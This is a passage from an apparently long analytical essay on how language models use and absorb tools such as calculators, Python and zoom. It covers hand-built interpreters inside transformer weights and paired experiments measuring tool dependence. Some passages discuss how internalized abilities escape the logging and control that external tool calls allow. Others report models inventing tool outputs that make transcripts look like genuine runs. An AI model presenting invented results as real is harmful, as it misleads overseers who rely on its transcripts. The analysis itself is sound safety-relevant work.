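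These practices follow the one-agent argument on ability. In *SpatialCLI*, the researchers' 8-billion-parameter model scored nearly 19 points lower on their own test without tools than with them, so an evaluator who tested it only without tools would have underestimated what it could do with them.

But the Code distinguishes a model from its tools. It lists the ability to use tools as a capability, and lists access to tools separately as an affordance, meaning a feature of the model's configuration or surroundings that affects what it can do. This matches how training works, which puts the skill of calling a calculator in the weights while the calculator stays outside them. A further list covers propensities, such as a tendency to invent facts or perform unreliably. The Commission also treats models and AI systems as legally distinct. A model becomes part of an AI system only when somebody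 adds other components, such as a user interface.

### What "no difference" would require

The one-agent argument concludes that a missing ability is no comfort if a tool supplies it. It is a much stronger claim that the tool's place makes no difference to risk. Suppose one system multiplies with a calculator and another does it in its weights, and both usually get the answer right. To call them indistinguishable for risk purposes, an assessor would have to find them alike on four tests:

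1. What the system can do. Both complete the same tasks about as often, at similar cost in time and money.
2. How it fails. Both make the same kinds of mistake, in the same circumstances.
3. What outsiders can see. Somebody who monitors the systems can learn as much about how one reached its answer as about the other.
4. What outsiders can change. Somebody who wants to limit, correct or remove the ability can do it as easily in both.

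The argument applies directly to ability. By this argument, an assessor should give the calculator system full credit for every product it gets right, just as if the network had done the work. The assessor still has to measure whether the two systems are equally able, and the argument holds only while the calculator is connected. But if they perform equally well, the assessor shouldn't rate one as less able because its calculator is outside the network.

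Two systems with equal scores can fail in different ways. Suppose each gets 70 of 1,000 word problems wrong. The system with a calculator may always compute correctly but sometimes write down the wrong sum, as Mohsenvand's small model did. The other, which does arithmetic inside its network, may always write down the right sum but sometimes get a digit wrong in the answer. An auditor who checks every written sum with a separate calculator would catch all 70 of the second system's errors and none of the first's. The systems may also respond differently when conditions change. Longer numbers don't cause problems for the calculator but may cause the network to make errors, while an outage of the calculator service stops only the systems that depend on it.

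An external call is also easier for outsiders to see. The operator can log the call and its result because they pass between two programs. When a network multiplies in its weights, there is no such exchange to log. The written transcript doesn't reliably show which of these happened, since a model can invent tool results, as the *Tool-to-Self* model did.

One of Clark and Chalmers's own examples shows that whether something is inside or outside affects what other people can change. They imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical to Otto but whose notebook gives the museum's address as 51st Street. Otto walks to 53rd Street and his twin walks to 51st. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is an active part of Otto's mind, but the example also shows that somebody who can edit the notebook can redirect Otto without touching his brain. An operator can replace or withdraw a model's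 calculator in the same way. To remove multiplication from a network, the developer would have to change its weights, which might also change other abilities.

Supporters of the third view can reply that such control is worth little when the tool is a free program that anyone with a copy of the weights can connect. This reply is fair for calculators but weaker for tools that are expensive, rare, or hosted on a few companies' computers. It also depends on who holds the weights, which the one-agent argument doesn't address.

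Equal ability is also not enough to establish similar safety under the European Commission's Code. A company can avoid some testing, such as evaluation by independent outsiders, if it shows that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also foresee no materially different way for harm to occur, and must know of no difference in architecture, propensities, affordances or safety measures that would materially raise the risk. A model that had absorbed its checker could match the earlier version's scores and still fail this comparison, for instance if the safety measures had relied on the checker being separate.

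### Fields without an exact checker

Even the claim about ability holds only for what tools can supply. Exact checkers exist for arithmetic, running code and formal proof, but no program can determine for certain whether a message will persuade its reader or whether an untried laboratory procedure will work. People who doubt that language models make dangerous agents say that the models can't reliably foresee the results of their actions. On this objection, tool training makes models better at mathematics and programming without giving them that foresight.

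The usual reply is that agents can write and run their own tests when they enter a new field. ReTool's model wrote its own search program for the puzzle about divisibility by 7, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote usable critics for Gundawar and colleagues' scheduling problems. Gwern makes the broader point with a robot arm that has to learn to grip an object. A collection of random movements would probably contain no successful grips to learn from. An agent can use the world as its checker by trying its best movement, seeing whether the arm holds or drops the object, adjusting and trying again.

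The quality of a test that an agent writes is limited by the agent's understanding of the problem. The puzzle and scheduling problems also had answers that people could check exactly, so they are weak evidence about fields where nobody can do that.

Testing in the world avoids the problem of a mistaken program, but it is often slow and noisy. Suppose an agent wants to know which of two charity appeals works better, and 2% of readers would donate after reading one and 3% after reading the other. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the agent would need to send each version to about 3,800 people, whereas a calculator can check a multiplication in a single call. The recipients would be strangers, and some might complain.

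Still, an agent doesn't need a sound checker to be dangerous. Soundness matters most to someone who has to trust every answer. An agent that usually fails can achieve its goal if it can try many times and recognize success. Lacking an exact checker limits it most when attempts take a lot of resources, when a failure would expose it, or when it can't tell that it has failed.

The objection also weakens a reassurance its supporters relied on, that a capable agent would need outside programs, which people could withhold. In a field with no such program, a model that does badly is less of a threat. But a model that does well there, perhaps because it learned from a great deal of human writing, already has the ability in its weights, so people have no checker to withhold.

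## Which checkers a network could absorb in principle

Withholding a checker only limits a model that can't do the checker's work itself. AdaTIR and *Tool-to-Self* tested how much of that work particular models took over. A separate question is how much any network could take over, whatever its training. Two theorems by Lin and Xu about what a language model gains from a tool are the starting point.

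### A function that nobody can guess

Lin and Xu begin with the "invisible leash", a result by other researchers about reinforcement learning without tools. Training with verifiable rewards can make a model's existing solutions more probable, but it can't add a solution that the model had no chance of writing. Lin and Xu's first theorem is that a tool enlarges the model's support, which is the set of texts it has some chance of writing.

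The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary device that answers each new question with m random bits and gives the same answer if asked again. A model that can query the oracle always gets the answer, while a model without it has to guess and is right with probability 2^−m. For m = 10 that is 1 in 1,024, and for m = 256 it is about 1 in 10^77. If the model with the tool writes a complete correct rollout with probability P, the same model without the tool writes it with probability P · 2^−m.

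Language models give every possible token at least a tiny probability, so in practice their support already contains every text and can't grow. Lin and Xu therefore count only texts whose probability is at least some threshold ε. They claim that the model with the tool has all the texts above this threshold that the text-only model has, and more.

Their proof of the first half of this claim leaves out the threshold ε. They argue that a model with a tool can write any text-only solution by never making a call. This shows that the solution has some probability, but not that the probability reaches ε. Suppose ε is 1%, and the text-only model writes a certain hand-worked solution 1.5% of the time. A model that calls its tool in half its attempts might write that solution only 0.75% of the time, which is below the threshold. The proof can't assume a model that never calls its tool, because the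 second half needs a model that does.

The gap can be closed by using the same weights in both systems and counting only rollouts in which every tool result is true. A rollout without calls is then equally probable in both. A rollout with a call is at least as probable with the tool, because the tool is certain to supply a result that the text-only model would have to write itself. The repaired theorem is correct, but it compares one set of weights with and without a tool, so it doesn't cover what further training could put into the weights.

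Further training could store some of the oracle's answers in the network's weights, but not many. The answers follow no rule, so the network would have to learn them one at a time. If questions are 40 binary digits long and answers 256, the full table of answers takes up about 35 terabytes, while a model with 27 billion 16-bit weights takes up 54 gigabytes.

Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealized version of functions such as SHA-256, which scrambles a file of any length into 256 binary digits. But SHA-256 is a short public program that applies 64 rounds of simple operations to each block of input. A model that knew the rounds could work them out in text, slowly and with some risk of error, much as it works out a long multiplication. The same is true of a calculator's operations, but not of the oracle's.

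### Ten million steps

Working things out in text uses tokens, and the second theorem deals with a limit on them. Lin and Xu give the model a fixed token budget that covers the question, everything the model writes and everything its tools return. A strategy is feasible if at least one way of carrying it out fits within the budget.

Suppose a problem requires the model to check every whole number up to ten million. As a program, this is a loop:

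for i in range(10000000): check(i)

The program, including the definition of the check, takes a few dozen tokens, and the interpreter needs to return only the result. Written out, the same strategy begins "for n = 1, I perform the check" and continues for every number, which takes ten million tokens even at one token per number. Responses in Lin and Xu's experiments could have at most 16,384 tokens, so the written version would be about 610 times too long.

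The proof shows that for every token budget, some problems are too large for the text-only model to work through. The theorem is worded more strongly, saying that a single problem size defeats the model "for any token budget". That can't be right, because checking ten million numbers at twenty tokens each fits easily into a budget of a billion. The problem size in the proof depends on the budget, so a model with a larger budget can handle larger problems, and no particular size is out of reach for every budget.

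The theorem also rules out only a method, not the answer, because two solutions count as the same strategy only if they use the same algorithm. For example, adding the whole numbers up to ten million with a loop takes ten million steps, but a model that knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 gets 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. The budget is measured in tokens, so the interpreter's ten million steps don't count toward it, although a processor still has to carry them out.

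Lin and Xu also tested their claims by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to use a Python interpreter and comparing it with the original model working in text. The trained model solved 82.0% of 512 hard competition problems at least once in 256 attempts, and the original solved 68.4%. More attempts did not close the gap, although on AIME 2024 it shrank from 15 points with one attempt to under 7 with 256. On 1.8% of the 512 problems, the original succeeded at least once and the trained model never did. The two models differ both in their weights and in having a tool, so we can't tell from their scores how much more training in text alone would have improved the original.

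### Facts and rules

A telephone directory is the everyday counterpart of the random oracle, since nobody can derive a stranger's number from a rule. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* that the number of such facts a model can hold in its weights is limited by how many weights it has, whereas a model that looks them up with a tool has no such limit. A later version of the paper, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, reports that models with the tool consistently beat memorizing models in controlled experiments.

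The size of a network's weights limits how many facts it can memorize. A random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits of information. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits, so it can hold at most about 3.9 billion numbers, even if it stores nothing else. A model with a directory needs only a general procedure for turning a name into a query and copying the reply, and that procedure is the same size for a thousand names or a trillion. "Unbounded" here describes only the model's share of the work, since the directory still needs storage for every number.

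*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) finds sharp thresholds of this kind for the simplest sort of network memory, a d-by-d grid of weights that links each of p inputs to one of many possible outputs. The threshold depends on p · log p / d², so twice as many weights store a little less than twice as many links. In tests on real language models, *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) similarly found that recall of scholarly references rises with a model's number of weights and with how often the topic appears in training data. The fitted curve explains about 60% of the variation across sixteen models, and the pattern held across 38 models. Larger models gained mainly on less-cited work, where smaller ones had been inventing references.

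The limit on facts doesn't carry over directly to arithmetic. *T1* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a checker that tests whether a + b = c, and argues that a model has to memorize much of the table of sums unless it has the tool. For numbers below 10,000, the full table has about two trillion entries, far too many for a small model to store. But addition follows a rule that takes a few lines to write down, and a network that has the rule doesn't need the table. The limit is therefore a poor guide to calculators, code interpreters and the kernels of proof checkers, all of which apply compact rules to whatever input they receive.

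### A computer built into the weights

The strongest evidence that such rules can fit inside a network is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, whose weights nobody trained. Percepta, a company that develops AI systems for large institutions, announced it in March 2026. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes how its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction language into which compilers can translate C programs. The network executes programs without an outside tool, and Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) advertises "arbitrary C programs for millions of steps".

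To add 3 and 5, the network reads a short program: store 3, store 5, add, output. It then writes out the program's execution step by step: 3, 5, 8, output 8, halt. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

Memory is the difficult part. An ordinary computer overwrites a variable when it changes, but a transformer can only add tokens to the end of its text, so to read a variable it has to find the latest value among everything it has written. It does this with attention, in which each earlier token has a key and a value, and the current step forms a query. The network multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and in this design it takes the value whose key scores highest.

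Keys with only two numbers are enough. In an independent rebuild of the network that austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, describes, position j has the key (2j, −j²). A query for position i is (i, 1), so the score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is highest when j equals i. In a search for position 5, the keys of positions 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. Because the scores rise to one peak and then fall, software can home in on the peak, much as a person finds a word in a dictionary, and needs only a few dozen comparisons among a million entries. An ordinary transformer compares the query with every key, so each new token costs more than the one before. In the rebuild, the faster search was 35 times as fast at 50,000 entries.

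Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, and a famously hard Sudoku solved in under three minutes. At that speed, the network could run the loop over ten million numbers without a tool. If each check took ten instructions of five tokens each, the network would write 500 million tokens in about four and a half hours, compared with seconds in Python. The network is tiny, with seven layers and 36 numbers to represent each token, but its keys and values for that many tokens would fill about a terabyte unless the software discarded some.

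*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) had already shown that a transformer can act as a computer. It described networks with specially chosen weights that run in a loop, with an input that holds both the instructions and the memory. These networks could emulate a calculator, a linear algebra library and even an algorithm for training neural networks. Percepta's loop is the ordinary process of writing one token after another, and the fast search makes long runs practical. *Loom* (2026), which presents another hand-built computer of this type, points out that the memory of Percepta's network grows as a program runs, whereas Loom's stays the same size.

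### Built by hand, not learned

Percepta's software calculated the interpreter's weights without any training, so Tzamos can guarantee that the network will execute a correct program correctly. No trained network has this guarantee. A checker can therefore stay sound inside a network if somebody designs that part of the network to follow the checker's rules exactly.

The guarantee covers only the execution of the program, so the program itself can still be wrong. For example, a C program that multiplies 4,739,268,105 by 8,216,570,943 as ordinary 64-bit integers returns 2,047,044,455,210,569,783, because the true product is too large for 64 bits and the excess is lost. An exact interpreter returns the same wrong number whether it runs inside or outside the network.

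Percepta published its post without code or weights, so the first outside check was a rebuild from the description, which took a software architect and an AI system a day and a half. Their network has 12 instructions and 964 calculated weights, and on every test program its record matched a conventional interpreter's token for token. It has no multiplication instruction and uses repeated addition instead, so the ten-digit product would take more than four billion additions. The rebuild showed that the method works, but it did not test Percepta's speed or its Sudoku results. By 25 March Percepta had published a repository, transformer-vm, that compiles programs into transformer weights. According to *mlx-transformer-vm*, an outside programmer's partial translation, the original includes an interpreter and a module for constructing weights, so other people can now inspect the construction.

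The pair who did the rebuild also tried to train a network to execute programs, which Percepta had never claimed to do. After training that moved from easy programs to harder ones, the network executed 39 of 50 test programs without a mistake. It had learned to fetch the two numbers for an addition but struggled to add them. One amateur attempt doesn't show that training must fail, and Bai and colleagues' gradual removal of written steps worked for multiplication where ordinary training had failed. But training won't necessarily produce a calculator just because a network can contain one.

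Percepta also had not put its interpreter into a model that can hold a conversation. Tzamos suggests that the fast network could later be paired with a slower, more general one. Others have begun to build exact programs into ordinary language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on software called Qwenputer, whose creator describes it as a computer compiled into the weights of a pretrained language model.

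In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) widened two open models, of 3 and 4 billion weights, and used the extra width for circuits that add, subtract and multiply, without using any training examples. The circuits contain one to two and a half million non-zero numbers, less than 0.06% of the total. On 1,200 arithmetic problems with numbers of up to six digits, the smaller model got 99.17% right and the larger one got all of them. Conventional further training on 12,800 examples reached only 42.2% and 61.7%, respectively. Sah also reports that the models passed all fourteen planned tests of their ordinary language ability, and that the circuit never switched on in 11,134 inputs outside its domain. These results come from a single-author preprint.

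The ten wrong answers from the smaller model disappeared when the circuit ran with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Sah proves that 32-bit rounding errors are too small to corrupt a carry within the circuit's range, but has no such proof for 16 bits. The same calculator in the weights can therefore be sound at one numerical precision and unsound at another. The circuit also handles only short multiplications, such as three digits by four, and cannot divide. Sah left out division to save width and numerical range, so its absence is an engineering limit.

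### Which limits would remain

Recurrent networks are a simpler kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) proves that such a network can always absorb a tool with a finite memory and a finite set of possible messages. The combined machine has to keep track of both memories at once, so if the network can be in 1,000 states and the tool in 50, then 50,000 states are enough. A calculator for numbers of up to ten digits is a tool of this type, although it has an enormous number of states.

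The result changes when the tool has unlimited memory. One fixed network with an endless tape can tell whether two strings of n binary digits are equal (the problem EQ_n) for every length n. Without the tape, a network needs at least 2^n states, because it has to store the whole first string while it reads the second, so any network of fixed size fails on long enough strings.

A transformer is in a better position, because it can reread its own text and so use it as a tape, up to the length of text it can process. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer that writes out its steps can run any program for a word RAM, the standard theoretical model of a computer. Each step of the program takes 2Kw + 3K + 1 tokens, where w is the number of bits in a machine word and K is the number of memory entries the program writes per step.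 With 32-bit words and three entries, that is 202 tokens. Percepta's design takes five or fewer, but in either design a long enough computation will exceed the length of text the transformer can process.

A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of work before it produces its next token. Long multiplication and division fit within that limit, at least in theory, and Sah's circuits answer without written steps. A loop that may run for any length of time does not fit, as Sah notes, and needs a written record. A model could therefore absorb a calculator and answer at once, but to absorb a general code interpreter it would have to write out the steps of long programs.

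The obstacles to absorbing calculators, code interpreters and the kernels of proof checkers are practical ones, namely the tokens, time, memory and numerical precision required, and the difficulty of finding the right weights. A network's lack of unlimited memory is a limit in principle, but it matters little in practice because outside computers have finite memory too. They have much more of it, though, and can overwrite it.

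Missing information is a firmer barrier. A model can't absorb a checker that relies on data the model never receives, such as a programming contest's secret test cases or a password record that only a bank holds. *Tool-to-Self* calls such checkers information-bound. If the model does receive the data, the limit on stored facts applies.

Checking a Lean proof takes both rules and facts. A network could in principle hold the kernel's rules. The theorems in Mathlib are more like facts, and a network checking proofs without the library would need to store their statements in its weights or read them in its prompt. These statements would take up more space than the rules.

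## What training with a tool leaves in the weights

ToRL, ReTool and similar projects trained models with a tool but, unlike AdaTIR, *Tool-to-Self* and *SpatialCLI*, did not try to get the models to work without it. Switching the tool off after this ordinary kind of training shows how the training changed the model itself.

### One model, two tests

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. In a paired test, researchers measure a checkpoint's tool gap by giving it the same questions with and without its tools. They can't get this number from the published comparisons for ToRL and ReTool, because those compare different models.

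One paired test shows how much a finished model relies on its tools. To see what the training changed, researchers need a second paired test from before it. The four scores then obey a simple identity:

change in tool-available accuracy = change in tool-free accuracy + change in tool gap

Suppose training with a calculator raises a model's score from 40% to 55% in tests without the calculator and from 50% to 70% in tests with it. Fifteen of the 20 points gained with the calculator also appear without it, and the other five come from the gap between the two scores widening from 10 points to 15. The 15-point gain doesn't necessarily mean the model learned arithmetic from the calculator. It may have become better at reading the questions, which it could have learned without a calculator. To check this, researchers have to repeat the training without the tool.

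The size of the gap also depends on how researchers switch the tool off. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tried two ways on a model that reads images. Before further training, the model scored 61.2% with its tool, 53.0% when the prompt didn't mention the tool, and 40.0% when the prompt described the tool but the software refused to run it. The gap is 8 points by the first method and 21 by the second. They chose the first because the second handicaps the model by describing a tool it can't use.

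### A zoom tool that became less harmful

Ma and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion weights) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion), with a crop-and-zoom tool, which cuts out part of an image and returns it enlarged. Only Qwen3-VL had trained with this tool before its release. Both went through reinforcement learning on about 15,000 questions, with a reward only for correct answers, and then answered six sets of questions about fine detail in images.

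| Model | Tool-free accuracy (%), before → after | Tool-available accuracy (%), before → after | Tool gap (points), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4 → 63.4 | 41.9 → 65.4 | −6.4 → +2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0 → 69.3 | 61.2 → 74.2 | +8.2 → +4.9 |

After training with the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 23.4 points higher when the tool was available and 15.0 points higher when it wasn't. Qwen3-VL improved more without the tool than with it, so the gap between its scores with and without the tool shrank.

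Ma and colleagues estimate that over 70% of the progress appears without the tool. They got this figure by adding up the sizes of the changes in tool-free accuracy and in the tool gap throughout training, not by comparing final scores. The gap's share of that total was 30% for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. A shrinking gap counts the same as a growing one in this sum, and the uncertainty is wide. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gap's share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 41%, and it was 36% by the final scores alone. It is safe to say that most of the improvement appears without the tool for both models, but not to give an exact percentage.

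To explain the gap, they split it into four parts, each comparing the result on a question without the tool to the result when the tool is available. They call the tool's description in the prompt the "schema." The last column gives an invented example with 100 questions, 60 of which the model answers correctly without the tool.

| Part | Without the tool | With the tool available | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
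| Call gain | Wrong | Calls the tool, right | +6 |
| Schema gain | Wrong | Doesn't call it, right | +2 |
| Call harm | Right | Calls the tool, wrong | −3 |
| Schema harm | Right | Doesn't call it, wrong | −1 |

The parts add up to a tool gap of four points, which gives 64 correct answers with the tool. A very different model could have the same gap if the tool repaired 30 answers and spoiled 26.

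In both models, training mainly made zooming in less harmful. When Qwen2.5-VL zoomed in on a question it could already answer without the tool, it got the answer wrong 39.8% of the time before training and 4.4% afterwards. For Qwen3-VL, the rate fell from 15.7% to 6.8%. The rate at which zooming in corrected wrong answers hardly improved. When Qwen2.5-VL zoomed in on a question it got wrong without the tool, it reached the right answer 9.7% of the time before training and 13.2% afterwards, a change well within the margin of error. Qwen3-VL's rate fell from 41.1% to 36.6%. Part of the reason is that the easier failures disappear as a model improves, so the remaining ones are harder to correct. On the questions the models had failed before training, zooming in did become much more successful.

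Ma and colleagues examined by hand questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong before and after training, with and without the tool. In 52 of the 99 cases where the model zoomed, it cropped the wrong part of the image. In another 37, the crop contained the answer but the model still got it wrong.

They also ran a control that the identity can't replace, putting two further copies through the same reinforcement learning with no tool. When tested without tools, these copies scored 64.4% and 67.8%, against 63.6% and 68.1% for the copies trained with zoom. The model's tool-free improvement therefore came from practice on the questions, with no measurable contribution from the tool.

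### When a model gives up its tool

Another experiment with zooming did seem to show a lasting benefit. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) trained Mini-o3, a version of Qwen2.5-VL that had already learned to zoom, on 1,200 questions about how objects in photographs are arranged in space. The share of its rollouts that used the tool fell from about 20% early in training to about 2% by step 80, yet accuracy rose to 59.2%. An identical copy that could not zoom in training or testing reached 58.1%.

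Kim and colleagues conclude that the early zooming was scaffolding, a temporary support that improved the model even after it had stopped using the tool. That would be a form of transfer, but 1.1 points is weak evidence for it. When Ma and colleagues compared training with and without a tool, tool-free accuracy differed by nearly two points at a typical checkpoint, and in the end one model did slightly better with the tool in training and the other without it. Kim and colleagues also found that a reward for zooming kept the model zooming but barely raised its accuracy. Their best result came from a term that encouraged more varied attempts, and zooming gradually declined under that term too.

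A reward for correct answers favours calling only while calls lead to better answers. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derive a formula for the rise or decline in calls under the simplifying assumption that training only moves probability among a fixed set of rollouts:

rate of change of I = I(1 − I)(C − D)

I is the share of rollouts that call a tool, C is the success rate of those rollouts, and D is the success rate of the rest. If half the rollouts call a tool, and those succeed 40% of the time while the rest succeed 60% of the time, the rate is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.05, so tool calls become less frequent.

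Hu and colleagues then showed how much a model's training before reinforcement learning matters. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-VL to use two tools, zoom and Python, by having each copy imitate its own set of worked examples. Each set had 2,000 examples and a similar total length, and all three included the same 500 examples without tools. The other 1,500 contained one tool call each in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. All three models then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table gives their scores on 6,431 questions.

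| Calls in each worked example that used tools | Stage | With tools (%) | Without tools (%) | Tool gap | Questions with a call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After examples | 59.3 | 59.7 | −0.3 | 68 |
| 1 | After reinforcement | 67.7 | 67.7 | 0.0 | 75 |
| 2–3 | After examples | 47.4 | 62.1 | −14.7 | 59 |
| 2–3 | After reinforcement | 67.7 | 70.6 | −2.9 | 21 |
| 4 or more | After examples | 43.5 | 63.5 | −20.1 | 51 |
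| 4 or more | After reinforcement | 66.2 | 68.9 | −2.7 | 5 |

After imitating examples full of tool calls, the third model scored 20 points lower with its tools than without them. Reinforcement learning closed most of the gap, largely because the model stopped calling them. With tools available, the three finished models score within 1.5 points of one another, but one calls a tool on three questions out of four, another on one in twenty, and the remaining model is in between.

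Hu and colleagues suspect that the examples with many calls taught poor judgment because they contained little reasoning before each call, an average of 161 tokens compared with 623 in the first set. When they trained for longer on only the quarter of the third set with the most reasoning before its calls, the finished model scored higher on all five benchmarks.

### Python and a strong reasoning model

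Python is a better test than zooming of whether a model depends on a tool. A model may do well without the closer view that zooming gives, but Python can run searches that would take far too long to write out. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* gives scores with and without Python for two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion weights. Both could already reason at length in text, and the researchers named the trained versions TRICE-4B and TRICE-30B.

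The researchers first trained the student model to imitate rollouts by GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. Another candidate, MiniMax-M2.7, was about as accurate, but it wrote long, self-contained programs, whereas GPT-OSS-120B wrote short ones that reused earlier results. The short programs were easier for a 4-billion-weight student to learn. The researchers also selected problems on which GPT-OSS-120B did much better with Python than without. With this selection, the student scored 75.0% with the tool on one competition, HMMT 2025, compared with 69.6% when problems were selected at random.

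The student became much worse at working without Python after imitating 32,000 rollouts that all used it. Its text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It also ran out of space before finishing 44% of its answers, which the original model never did.

The transcripts show why. One problem asks for the smallest positive whole number that cannot be written as a sum of exactly 7,263 powers of two, each with a plus or minus sign. The model had no interpreter, but it wrote a Python program to test the version with four powers. It then made up the program's output, which listed 31 as impossible, and took this as evidence for a pattern. Running the program would have shown that 31 is possible, since it equals 16 + 8 + 8 − 1. The model did the same for five powers and got another false result. After more invented runs, it got stuck in a loop that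 repeated over 1,500 times until it reached the limit of 81,920 tokens.

The researchers describe the model as having internalized the cycle of writing code and reading results. Training put the habit of consulting an interpreter into the weights, but not the interpreter's ability to run code. As with the *Tool-to-Self* model, the transcript looks like one from a genuine run.

Mixing text-only rollouts into the training material partly reversed the decline in text-only performance. With the total still at 32,000 rollouts, text-only accuracy recovered to 49.0%, and the share of unfinished answers fell to 19%. Accuracy with Python barely changed, at 53.0% instead of 53.5%. The researchers then discarded rollouts longer than 16,000 tokens, which raised the with-tool score on HMMT 2025 from 78.3% to 82.5%.

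Imitation training also had to stop at the right time. The 30-billion-weight model first learned the outward form of tool use, making many calls of little value, and only later learned to call Python usefully. It then began to copy irrelevant traits of its teacher, such as the length of its answers. Reinforcement learning worked from a checkpoint taken after eight passes through the examples, but collapsed from checkpoints taken after one or sixteen.

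The reinforcement stage used 4,325 difficult problems and rewarded only correct answers, with no bonus for calling Python. Each problem appeared in two forms, one to solve with Python and one to solve in text.

| Test (%) | 4B original, no tool | TRICE-4B, no tool | TRICE-4B, Python | 30B original, no tool | TRICE-30B, no tool | TRICE-30B, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 82.5 | 79.2 | 96.7 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
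| HMMT 2025 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 54.3 | 58.5 | 71.3 | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 57.0 | 61.0 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| APEX 2025 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Published average | 58.2 | 61.7 | 72.2 | 67.1 | 72.8 | 81.9 |

The 30-billion-weight model rose from 67.1% without tools to 81.9% with Python, a gain of 14.8 points. When Python was switched off, it kept 5.7 of those points and lost 9.1. The smaller model gained 14.0 points, and without Python it kept 3.5 and lost 10.5. These figures use the published averages, which are not simple averages of the five tests. If every test counts equally, the models kept less of their gains without Python: 3.6 of 15.0 points for the larger model and 2.0 of 14.4 for the smaller.

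The smaller model's score without Python fell from 82.5% to 79.2% on AIME 2025 but rose on the other four tests. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, the drop amounts to eight fewer correct answers out of 240, which could easily be chance.

These splits use the original model's text-only score as the baseline. Using its score with Python available instead gives the tool a larger share of the gain, because the original models did worse when the prompt offered Python, even though they almost never called it. On BeyondAIME, the larger model scored 66.0% in text and 58.0% with Python available before training. Training raised its score with Python by 24.5 points, but its text-only score by only 5.0.

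The 9.1 points probably reflect the kind of work Python did. The researchers had another language model label what the code was for in each problem that TRICE-30B solved. That model labeled the code as exploration (working out small cases to find a pattern or searching through many combinations) more often than as exact arithmetic. Long searches can exhaust a text-only model's tokens, as Lin and Xu argued.

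The source of the other 5.7 points is less clear. The model also practised solving problems in text, which alone could account for them, and the paper has no copy of the model trained only in text for comparison.

### The missing control, and scores that don't match

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, did train a text-only copy, starting from the same 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Before training, the model scored 52.2% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning in text alone raised this to 69.2%. Their own method, which inserts hints to use Python where the model is uncertain, raised it to 73.5% with the tool available. Text-only training thus accounts for about 17 of the 21 points. Their main comparison has no tool-free score for the Python-trained model, so the last four points could come from dependence on the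 tool or from better mathematics. Imitation did damage here too, as a copy trained only to imitate successful rollouts with Python scored 44.3% even with the tool available, well below the original model's 52.2%.

Their results also show that combining figures from different papers can mislead. They measured the original model at 46.4% on AIME 2025 without tools, whereas the table above gives the same model 82.5%. They allowed it 16,384 tokens per answer instead of about 80,000, and used different sampling settings. Comparing that 46.4% with TRICE-4B's 96.7% with tools would suggest that Python added about 50 points, but the difference between TRICE-4B's own scores with and without tools is 17.5 points.

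The same mistake is easy to make with commercial models, whose developers choose their own token limits, number of attempts and test versions. Two scores form a pair only if one laboratory ran the same model on the same questions under the same limits and changed only its access to tools. For a frontier model, such a pair would show how much the finished product relies on its tools, but not how training changed the weights, unless the company also published scores from before the model learned to use tools. The paired results above come from open models with at most about 30 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about models that solve far more problems in text.

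### Dependence, damage and transfer

Models got worse after learning to imitate rollouts that were too uniform. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 20 points on text-only reasoning when every training example used Python. Hu and colleagues' third model was trained partly on text-only examples and did well without tools, but the examples with many tool calls left it 20 points worse when tools were available. Reinforcement learning reversed much of this damage. In one case it trained the model both with and without tools, and in the other the model gradually stopped making calls.

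Models depended on a tool when it did something they couldn't do in the space or with the information they had, as with Python's searches. *AutoTIR* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that learned through reinforcement learning to choose among several tools. Without them, its scores fell on every benchmark, most of all on mathematics and on questions that require specialist knowledge. The researchers switched the tools off by telling the model in the prompt not to use them. That instruction may have disrupted the model as well as removing the tools' help, as the refused zoom tool did in Ma and colleagues' test, so the fall may overstate the dependence.

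After reinforcement learning with a tool, models often showed partial transfer, meaning they scored higher without the tool than before training. The controls give little reason to think that the tool caused this improvement. Ma and colleagues got the same improvement with no tool in training, and most of the improvement in Li, Xu and colleagues' experiment came from training in text. To show that a model had absorbed Python, an experiment would need to compare the tool-free scores of two copies that differed only in whether they had trained with it, and none of these experiments did.

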